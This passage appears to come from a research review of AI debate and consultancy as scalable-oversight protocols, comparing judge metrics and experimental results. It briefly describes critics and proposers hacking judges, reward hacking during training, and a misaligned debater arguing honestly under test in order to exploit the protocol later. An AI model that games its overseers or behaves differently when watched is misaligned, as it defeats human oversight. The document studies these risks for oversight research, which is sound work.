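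Training is meant to make more of the proposer's solutions correct, so it changes *s*. A team that compared the two judges when 10% of solutions were correct would choose Q. If training then raised that share to 90%, P would be more accurate by 14.4 points. Real changes tend to be smaller. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, the share of correct solutions started slightly under two-thirds and peaked at about 75% with debate. An increase from 65% to 75% would raise P's accuracy from 88.2% to 91.0% and lower Q's from 82.8% to 82.0%. These changes are about as large as many of the gains a hill-climbing team would hope to detect.

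This problem mainly affects protocols in which a model chooses its own answer. If experimenters assign one debater the right answer and the other the wrong one, the mix of right and wrong answers cannot change. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also fixes the mix for consultancy, by defining accuracy as the average of the judge's scores when the consultant defends the right answer and when it defends the wrong one. P and Q would tie on that measure. In open consultancy, which Kenton and colleagues compared with the assigned version in 2024, the consultant picks its own answer, so the judge's score again depends on how often the consultant is right.

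### The Matthews correlation coefficient

A judge who accepts every solution is 90% accurate when nine in ten solutions are correct. That is higher than Q's accuracy, even though Q can tell good solutions from bad ones. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with the proposer, and an accuracy score can reward that inclination. For this reason, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used macro-F1 instead of accuracy in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Macro-F1 scores a judge separately on correct and wrong solutions, then averages the two scores with equal weight.

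Kenton and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four cells of the table:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0, and a judge who is always wrong scores −1. For a judge who accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which statisticians usually count as 0. Kenton and colleagues wanted a measure that would reveal judge hacking, whether the proposer was getting the judge to accept wrong solutions or the critic was getting it to reject correct ones. They also wanted it to depend less than accuracy does on the mix of correct and wrong solutions.

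It still depends on the mix to some extent, as the formula shows when rewritten with the acceptance rates. If *r* is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts, then

MCC = (*a* − *b*) × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / (*r*(1 − *r*)))

Both judges have the same *a* − *b*, the rate of accepting correct solutions minus the rate of accepting incorrect ones, at 0.68. The Matthews correlation multiplies this difference by a square root that depends on the share of solutions that are correct, and that share affects P, the lenient judge, differently from Q, the strict one. With half the solutions correct, P scores 0.71 and Q scores 0.68. With nine in ten correct, P leads by 0.72 to 0.46, and with one in ten correct, Q leads by 0.52 to 0.42. The ranking under macro-F1 reverses in the same way. Both measures stop a judge from scoring well by always giving the same verdict, but neither guarantees that a ranking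 will stay the same after training.

Kenton and colleagues defined reward hacking as a decline in MCC during training, but MCC can also fall because the proposer improves. Q's MCC would fall from 0.68 to 0.46, with no hacking, if the proposer went from 50% to 90% correct. In their run without a critic, the proposer's accuracy eventually fell too, so an improving proposer cannot explain the whole decline there. Still, a team that sees MCC fall should check the two acceptance rates before blaming the proposer.

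### The agent score difference

If a proposer in training gets a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the difference *a* − *b* is how much more reward it can expect for a correct solution than for a wrong one. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery based their measure, the agent score difference (ASD), on a similar comparison.

To calculate it, an experimenter takes a question with two possible answers and runs the protocol twice. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability that the judge then gives to the false one. The score is

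ASD = log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>

In an example from Sudhir and colleagues, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the case for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 after hearing the case for it, so the ASD is about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. A positive score means that the agent does better by telling the truth.

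The logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors for their experiments. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (*p*<sub>true</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub>). If P and Q simply accepted or rejected each answer at their usual rates, both would average 1.36, whatever the mix.

Sudhir and colleagues call judge accuracy the wrong metric for alignment and illustrate why with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the agent chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score above 90% on judge accuracy while providing no oversight. Its agent score difference (ASD) is zero because the judge would believe a lie just as readily.

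They also object to the usual baselines. A judge working alone may have less information than one who has read a debate, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. Assigned consultancy is also a weak baseline, and open consultancy's score reflects how truthful today's models happen to be. ASD compares the rewards for lying and for telling the truth, so it doesn't require an assumption about how often an agent will lie.

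The objection has less force when two identical debaters speak simultaneously. Swapping the agent's side then changes nothing in the transcript, because the opponent takes the other side. As a result, *p*<sub>false</sub> equals 1 − *p*<sub>true</sub>, and ASD can be calculated from the judge's score alone. A team that only wants to improve this type of debate loses little by measuring judge accuracy. The choice of measure matters much more when a team compares debate with consultancy or lets the models choose their answers.

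Sudhir and colleagues tried ASD on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the wrong answers, and GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. The judge alone scored 1.24, and a protocol meant to resemble RLHF, in which the judge reads one argument for one side, scored 1.23. Consultancy, where the judge could also question the agent, scored between 0.28 and 0.37.

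Consultancy's low scores suggest that this judge was easier to mislead when it could ask questions. Debate had only a modest advantage over the judge alone. For these two protocols, the scores translate into average probabilities on the right answer of about 86% for the best version of debate and 81% for the judge alone. Because the judge already did well alone, debate had little room to improve on it. Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative.

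The paper also tests whether ASD rises as agents become more persuasive, to help predict how a protocol would work with stronger models. ASD did rise in debate. But the test used only five agent set-ups, and the estimated slope ranged from −7.2 to 6.8 across the four versions of consultancy, so these trends are a poor basis for a forecast.

ASD is meaningful only if an agent instructed to argue for the false answer lies in much the way a misaligned model would. It is also an average, so it can be high even when lying is strongly rewarded on a few questions. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well, since a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses could be catastrophic.

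### Better verdicts and better solutions

Proposal accuracy is the share of solutions in the top row of the confusion table, (*TP* + *FN*) divided by the total. Judge accuracy is the share on the diagonal, (*TP* + *TN*) divided by the total. Only the true positives count toward both, so one can rise while the other falls.

Judge Q shows that judge accuracy can fall when proposal accuracy rises. If training takes a proposer from 50% to 90% correct, and Q judges correct and incorrect solutions as accurately as before, judge accuracy drops from 84% to 80.8%. If training instead leaves only 10% of solutions correct, judge accuracy rises to 87.2%. A team that kept whichever training method gave the higher judge accuracy would therefore keep the one that made the proposer worse. Something similar can happen in practice. Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which the proposer became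 more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge.

Developers who use verdicts to filter a model's work also need to know what share of the accepted solutions are correct. When one solution in ten is correct, Q is right 87.2% of the time. But in every 1,000 solutions, it accepts 80 correct ones and 108 wrong ones, so most of the solutions it accepts are wrong.

The kind of error also matters for training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal regard false positives as worse than false negatives, because false positives teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false negatives only withhold reward from good answers. By that standard, Q is the better source of rewards, even though it rejects a fifth of the correct solutions. But reinforcement learning favours attempts that receive more reward than others, so if a judge keeps rejecting one kind of correct solution, the model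 will learn to avoid it.

Average error rates also become less informative once a proposer can search for the judge's mistakes. P and Q are both 84% accurate on an even mix of right and wrong solutions, and both have the same average difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. But suppose that each wrong solution has an independent chance of getting past the judge, 30% with P and 12% with Q. A proposer that makes eight wrong attempts would get at least one past P 94% of the time and past Q 64% of the time.

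Accuracy also doesn't measure how firmly a judge decides. In the 2026 training study, the proposer's reward is its share of eight votes. A five-to-three vote for the proposer and a unanimous one produce the same majority verdict, but the first earns it 0.625 and the second earns it 1. A protocol could therefore improve the reward considerably without changing a single majority verdict. It could also improve the verdicts with little improvement in the reward, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal caution that better labels do not guarantee better trained models.

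### What the judge already knew

A judge may also be right without any help from the protocol. The clearest evidence comes from a simpler method than debate, in which a person chats with a language model. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people using this method answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

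In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined the transcripts. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on academic and professional subjects, participants took an average of 4.52 turns when they reached the right answer and 5.60 when they reached the wrong one. Each additional turn was associated with 7% lower odds of being right. The gap was wider in a replication that Bowman and colleagues had run with a stronger model, with 3.61 turns for right answers and 5.80 for wrong ones. If cross-examination had produced the gains, one might have expected longer conversations to improve accuracy.

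Recchia and colleagues proposed the simpler explanation that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions and would guess on the others, while the model gets 70% of each group right. The person alone would get 47.5% and the model alone 70%. Together they would get 79%, even if the person caught no mistakes that required scrutiny. If the model improved to 98%, working together would add only 0.6 points to the model's score, and it would add nothing once the model knew everything the person knew.

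The original study also tested people on QuALITY, where they did not have time to read the stories in full and general knowledge was of little use. Right and wrong answers on QuALITY followed conversations of almost the same length, 4.53 and 4.54 turns. The MMLU result may also have arisen because people talk longer about questions they find hard. The turn counts make deference plausible but don't prove it, and people working with the model also did better on QuALITY, where deference to prior knowledge cannot explain the gain.

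Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know, and people no longer outperformed the model. They gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban (a constructed language), and chose the questions so that the model was right on 75%. People were right on 55% before talking to the model. Those who only talked to it then reached 69%, significantly worse than the model alone. Those who also read the model's arguments for both answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model.

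The main experiment gave people more time and better tools. The 106 participants, all freelancers, answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them scored 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so participants would have scored slightly higher by accepting all of its answers.

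Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed a wrong answer and concluded that the AI must be right. This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants were still less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so they were not deferring blindly, but they caught too few errors to do better than if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer.

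These results show that an accuracy of 74% can look respectable even when a judge who accepts everything would get 75%. Neither experiment tested a debate of several rounds, so the results do not show that debate fails. In the conference version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a baseline. They say they know of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with a leading model as an open consultant.

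The smaller experiment also shows why calibration is no substitute for accuracy. A judge is well calibrated if the claims it considers 75% likely turn out to be true 75% of the time. If a model is right 75% of the time, a judge who gives every answer a 75% probability is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. Recchia and colleagues measured participants' probabilities with the Brier score, which averages the squared distance from the truth, so lower is better. The group that had read arguments for both answers scored 0.376, and the other group scored 0.329. They attributed the difference to the second group's greater confidence in a model that was usually right. A team hill-climbing on the Brier score would therefore have dropped the arguments. Yet in an exploratory analysis, the group that had read them was more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, where oversight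 was most needed.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also reject a flawed solution because of an error that isn't there. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for detecting this, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and marked or described the errors. A model first classifies a solution as flawed or not, then gets a separate score for identifying the actual flaw. One set of programming examples consists entirely of arguments that correctly call a program wrong but give the wrong reason, and judge accuracy would count them all as successes.

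When a protocol gets worse on harder questions, judges may be making more mistakes that favour neither side, or debaters may be winning with false objections. Judge accuracy falls in both cases, but only winning with false objections would teach a model to be dishonest. An experimenter who knows where the real errors are can tell the two cases apart.

Scoring only the final answer creates a related difficulty, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Their judge had to decide whether the proposer's final number was right, and faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. A judge that found a real mistake therefore could not simply reject the solution, and might have to solve the problem itself. This makes the judge's task harder than finding a flaw, which is where a critic is supposed to help most.

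### When accuracy is a reasonable target

Judge accuracy works best for comparing versions of one protocol on the same questions, with the same debaters and assigned sides, so that the mix of right and wrong answers stays fixed. It also works best when judges know little beforehand, like those in the study by Michael and colleagues, who started close to 50%. Where these conditions can't be met, researchers can report the gain over the judge alone and, if models choose their own answers, the gain over accepting every answer. Accuracy is also a sensible goal when people will use the verdict directly and accepting a wrong answer is about as bad as rejecting a right one.

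For training, judge accuracy is more useful as an early screen. If a judge using a protocol does no better than chance on an even mix of right and wrong answers, its verdicts give the proposer little incentive to choose right answers, and the team can discard the protocol. A high score shows only that the protocol passed the screen with the debaters tested.

Researchers can always make an accuracy score more useful by also publishing how often the judge accepts correct solutions and how often it accepts incorrect ones. A developer can't work out these rates from a score of 84% alone, but can use P's rates of 98% and 30% to calculate the expected accuracy for any mix of correct and incorrect solutions, as long as the judge keeps behaving the same way.

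## What protocol experiments have found and how far the results carry over

The first attempts to help people with written debates failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read long stories and argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about them. Each argument came with one to three short extracts from the story. Then 194 online workers answered the questions with 90 seconds of access to the story. They rotated between seeing the story alone, with the extracts, and with both the extracts and the arguments. The extracts helped, but workers did best when they saw them without the arguments. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they distrusted the arguments.

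Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had not helped because the writers had not seen each other's work and so could not point out each other's mistakes. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

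Michael and colleagues kept the QuALITY dataset but changed almost everything else. Their judges could not open the story at all. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team, and the judge could question them for as many rounds as seemed worthwhile. Judges were 84% accurate across 154 debates and 74% accurate across 96 consultancies, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy several months after it began collecting debates.

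When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 kept reusing the same quotations, and it was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one.

Anthropic used models in every role of the debate. The judge, a version of Claude 2, finished at 77.7% accuracy, while a model trained on the same questions without the arguments scored 67.0%. However, judge accuracy did not clearly rise with debater strength, and a developer would want to see it rise before relying on debate with better models.

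The trend appeared a few months later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one another model rated most persuasive. With debate, model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. With consultancy, they reached 54% and 78%. In a tournament of 20 debaters, judges were more accurate when they watched two copies of a more persuasive debater, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The 21 human judges, selected from 30 recruits, had practised for weeks before the test.

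Kenton and colleagues then tried nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. On the three where the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, judges were again more accurate with debate than alone, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. Every judge did better still when it could read the article itself. On the text tasks where judge and debaters saw the same material, the results depended on the judge. Debate made Gemma less accurate than it was alone, helped GPT-3.5 slightly, and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate, but the debaters were the same model, so this judge had no stronger model to learn from. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the informative cases, and conclude that debate had little or no benefit. Debate still beat consultancy on all nine tasks.

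In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael returned to QuALITY and trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to win debates. Training raised judge accuracy by 4 points on 433 questions. They also traced the source of debate's advantage over consultancy by giving consultancy some of debate's features one at a time. Judge accuracy was 68% with ordinary consultancy. It rose to 72% when a consultant argued each side in a separate session and the experimenters averaged the judge's two estimates, and to 75% when the judge read both consultants together. With full debate, it was 77%.

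Hearing both sides therefore accounted for 7 of the 9 points, leaving about 2 for everything else, including the debaters' replies to each other. Debates with only one turn, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as those with two. This fits poorly with the theory of Irving and colleagues, who expected debate to work through refutation.

### One hill or several

The QuALITY studies that hid the story look like successive attempts to raise one number:

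| Study | Debaters | Judge | Judge without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | – | 80% | 78% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, trained | Claude 2, trained | 67% | – | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
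| Arnesen, Rein and Michael | Llama 3 8B, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, trained | – | 68% | 77% |

Model judges scored between 76% and 78% in all three studies that used them, but the scores are not directly comparable because the studies used different questions and debaters. Anthropic picked its questions at random, and a judge could answer two-thirds of them without seeing any arguments. Khan and colleagues kept only hard questions, on which their model judge scored at chance without help. Debate raised accuracy by about 11 points in Anthropic's study and 28 in Khan and colleagues'. The debaters in the 2024 training study were also much smaller models than GPT-4-Turbo.

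These experiments are better seen as separate efforts than as one series of improvements, because researchers changed the questions, debaters, judge and baseline along with the rules from one paper to the next. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement from no effect to 88% is due to better rules. Comparisons within a study are more informative because the experimenters changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

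Most of those comparisons found little or no change in accuracy. Kenton and colleagues cut the debate from three turns to one, had the debaters speak in sequence instead of simultaneously, stopped picking the best of four arguments, and gave the judge worked examples. None of these changes affected accuracy significantly. Asking the judge to reason step by step either made no difference or lowered accuracy. Khan and colleagues let human judges interrupt with questions, and accuracy stayed the same. The large changes in accuracy came from adding a second side, and from changing the models, the judges or the questions, which a hill-climbing team is supposed to hold fixed.

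This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reach a good protocol through many small rule changes, but it may partly reflect the debaters. Untrained models often make little use of a second round, and Kenton and colleagues thought that training might teach them to use it to attack an opponent's earlier claims. If so, a team working with today's prompted models would find rebuttals useless and remove them before training debaters that could have used them.

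### What the critic has to know

Debate produced its clearest gains when the judge could not see the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate with a judge that saw the whole problem and a proposed solution, so no information was missing. The solution was either a program for one of 976 competitive coding problems or an answer to one of 120 visual logic puzzles from a set called ARC-AGI-2. A critic read the solution, decided whether to agree or disagree with it, and explained why. The baseline was open consultancy.

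They tried five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker one from the same developer as judge. Debate changed macro-F1, their balanced alternative to accuracy, as follows:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
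| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the other two results are not. Where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

The judge's own skill at the task does not explain the split. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles and gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the coding problems and gained almost nothing. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that does not explain the split either.

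The results do fit a two-part condition. First, the critic has to be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution. In the gpt-oss pair the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better. Second, the judge has to check what the critic says. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal counted how often the judge had worked through the problem itself in transcripts where it reached the right verdict. In the three pairs that benefited, it did so at least 78% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so 67–82% of the time without a critic. With one, it did so only 16–31% of the time and began summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

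The first part of the condition is probably too strict as a general rule. Suppose a critic and a judge each classify 75% of solutions correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 37.5% of the solutions and both be wrong about 6.25%. A judge who could settle every disagreement correctly would reach almost 94%, even though the critic is no more accurate than the judge overall. The critic must catch errors that the judge misses. Models from the same developer may tend to miss the same errors, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal did not mix models from different developers.

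The paper calls the condition a hypothesis, since it tested only five pairs. The two parts of the condition always held or failed together, so the results don't show which matters more, or whether both just reflect more capable models. The size of the gain also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The consultancy judge improved while the debate judge stayed about the same, so nearly half the original gain had come from a prompt that suited the consultancy baseline badly.

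In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's score also ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have got nearly the same labels by asking the critic alone. Relying on the critic works when it is free to agree with a good solution and has no reason to mislead. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, the critic gained only from rejections, so the judge could learn nothing from the fact that it objected, only from the quality of the objection. The critic-advantage experiment measures how well a weak judge can use honest advice from a stronger model, which is useful to know but is an easier test than the one debate was meant to pass.

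Rebuttals again made no difference. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases as judges who saw the full exchange.

### Judges who start with an opinion

In most of these experiments, the judge began with no opinion about the answer. Outside the laboratory, people often have an opinion already, and it may be wrong. Two studies therefore asked judges for their answer both before and after the debate.

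Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three turns. The judges were less knowledgeable or less capable than the debaters, but there was no hidden text for them to ask about.

Carro and colleagues controlled for prior beliefs in two ways. First, they arranged their groups so that about half the judges held the correct belief about the general topic behind each pair of statements and half held the wrong one. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed, for instance, will tend to accept a false statement about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s. Second, they asked each judge to choose between the two specific statements both before and after seeing the debate. This design let them separate what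 judges learned from what they already knew, and count how many people the debate corrected and how many it misled. Each person judged only one debate, so no one could improve with practice.

The study divided its 507 human judges among five conditions. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Another group read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing, though it hints that they had learned something general.

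The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit of debate. A group of this size can easily start several points below 50% by luck, and its accuracy would then be expected to move back toward 50% when asked again. The consultancy group started near 50%, so no such rise would be expected there. Two other groups also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with other people or with models. One went from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across the three groups, average accuracy rose from about 48% to about 58%. That gain is still worthwhile, but people were wrong about two times in five even after reading a debate.

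The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* somewhat overstates the results for model judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that just missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models improved slightly or hardly changed.

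These models had probably seen the facts in training, so they began with high scores and had little room to improve. To make them start out wrong, Carro and colleagues told some of them to hold a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the model both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that sticks to the false belief may be following the first instruction, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. The finding that people can correct themselves therefore seems more reliable than the finding that models can't.

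People gained more accuracy from debate than most of the models did, but their final accuracy was far lower. A team that chose its judge by final accuracy would pick GPT-5.2 (90%) over people (58%). But GPT-5.2 could already answer most of the questions it got right before the debate, and that ability will not help on questions whose answers no one knows.

The other study used claims that people seriously dispute. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose 121 statements about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o, with access to sources, served as debater and consultant, and the judges could question it over three rounds. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

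Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Consultants persuaded many judges in both directions, but these shifts largely cancelled out in the average. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, half of them changed their minds.

Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so debate beat it by 15.2 points among mainstream judges but by only 4.7 points among sceptics, which was not a significant difference. They report that debate helped mainstream judges most, but its larger lead in that group reflects the effect of consultancy rather than a greater benefit from debate.

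A fairly small number of people in the United States judged the 448 debates. Each person judged several claims, so the results carry less information than they would if every debate had a different judge. Experts had already settled the claims, which concerned a subject that GPT-4o's training data covered extensively.

### Models standing in for people

Studies that used both people and models as judges had mixed results on which are more accurate. Khan and colleagues found that people were 12 percentage points more accurate on questions about stories the judges could not read. On the scientific statements, commercial models were much more accurate than people. On COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o without special instructions scored 69.8%, almost the same as people. It scored 78.5% when it judged as a persona with a given background and beliefs and the debaters knew the persona.

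The most likely explanation is that model judges have more background knowledge, while human judges are better at weighing arguments about unfamiliar material. Hiding a story from the judges removes the models' advantage. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure of this. For example, the judges in one had weeks of practice, while those in another judged only one debate.

A model can judge as accurately as people do and still be a poor substitute for them, because it can make different mistakes. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same claims that people had judged, again with debates, and it agreed with the human verdict 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent would agree 58% of the time. So GPT-4o and the human judges shared some mistakes, but many were different. A team that used GPT-4o to find where a protocol fails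 would fix some errors that people don't make and miss some that people do make.

Debaters' win rates seem to carry over from one model judge to another better than consultants' do. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters and consultants against one judge, then tested them with GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned what appealed to the judge they trained against. However, both judges were OpenAI models, and the experiment did not include human judges.

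### Whether the ranking of protocols carries over

A hill-climbing team needs protocols to rank in the same order when developers use them as they did on the test questions, even if their scores are lower.

The broadest finding, that judges are more accurate with debate than with consultancy, has held up fairly well. It held for both kinds of judge in Khan and colleagues' study, on all nine tasks in Kenton and colleagues' study, and for human judges of COVID-19 claims. It did not hold with GPT-4 debaters in 2023, with Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge of scientific statements, or in two of the five pairs on code and puzzles. Whether judges are more accurate with debate than alone matters more, but the results are much less stable. Debate has reliably helped when the judge lacked a text that the debaters could quote. Otherwise, the result has depended on the judge, the critic and the questions.

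There is hardly any evidence on finer choices between protocols, and some of it suggests that results from model judges may not carry over to people. A team with model judges would have good reason to drop rebuttals, since they use computing power and have not changed verdicts. But Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. There were only about two dozen wrong verdicts, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people may need a rule that model judges can do without. Voting may also help people more than models. Groups of people who read a debate and then voted reached 62.5% accuracy in the study by Carro and colleagues, up from 43.1%, while enlarging a panel of models from three to seven did not significantly improve its verdicts.

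Tuning on hidden texts can also produce rules that don't help with other tasks. Debates about a hidden story need software that verifies quotations. Without it, Khan and colleagues point out, the dishonest debater could invent another story to support the wrong answer. A team hill-climbing on such tasks would sensibly focus on rules about quoting, but those rules would do nothing for a judge who has the whole proof and can't tell whether the fourth step follows. Even code and logic puzzles called for different remedies. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that judges of puzzles tended to adopt the proposer's framing of the problem, while judges of code tended to take shortcuts instead of tracing what the program does. Making the judge work out its own answer first might help with puzzles but do little for code.

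Open-ended work is even further from what these studies tested, since every question had either two candidate answers or a solution that the experimenters could mark. The hope is that a critic can break a vague judgment, such as one about a research proposal, into smaller objections that a judge can check. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal propose this as a hypothesis to test and say that their experiments provide no evidence for or against it.

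A team can check how fragile its ranking of protocols is by rerunning the best three or four from the model-judged tests with human judges, and on a kind of task that wasn't used in tuning. If the order changes, the team learns which improvements suited only the original judge or questions. Khan and colleagues did something like this for one rule when they tested interruptions by the judge with both model and human judges, and found no benefit with either. That test used a single dataset, and most of the choices in a debate protocol have not been tested even that much.

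## How researchers can overfit to an accuracy benchmark

When a team tests its best-scoring protocol on new questions, accuracy will usually fall, even if the new questions are no harder. The team picked the protocol for its high score, which was probably due partly to luck. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds, all of which can occur in debate research.

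Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A protocol's measured accuracy is its true accuracy plus some chance error, so a team that selects for high measured accuracy selects partly for the error. No choice of measure avoids this, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to beat, because a statistician can estimate the noise and adjust the score for it.

Extremal Goodhart comes from pushing a measure beyond the range where it was known to work. Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. A team might therefore keep choosing more persuasive debaters until they could make either side sound right.

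Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't improve the target. Good debates help judges reach the right verdict, so accuracy is evidence of good debates. But a team can also raise accuracy by switching to judges who already know the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from ordinary reward models, where informative answers tend to be long, but selecting long answers does not make them more informative.

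Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. A critic that is rewarded for rejections may learn to get them with harsh but empty objections. A misaligned debater might argue honestly during tests so that researchers keep a protocol it can exploit later.

### Selecting protocols and training debaters

Two separate loops optimise the judge's verdict. Training changes the debaters so that they win more verdicts, whether or not their arguments are right. Researchers change the debate protocol so that more verdicts match the ground truth. A training run may try many thousands of arguments, while a research team may try a few dozen protocols.

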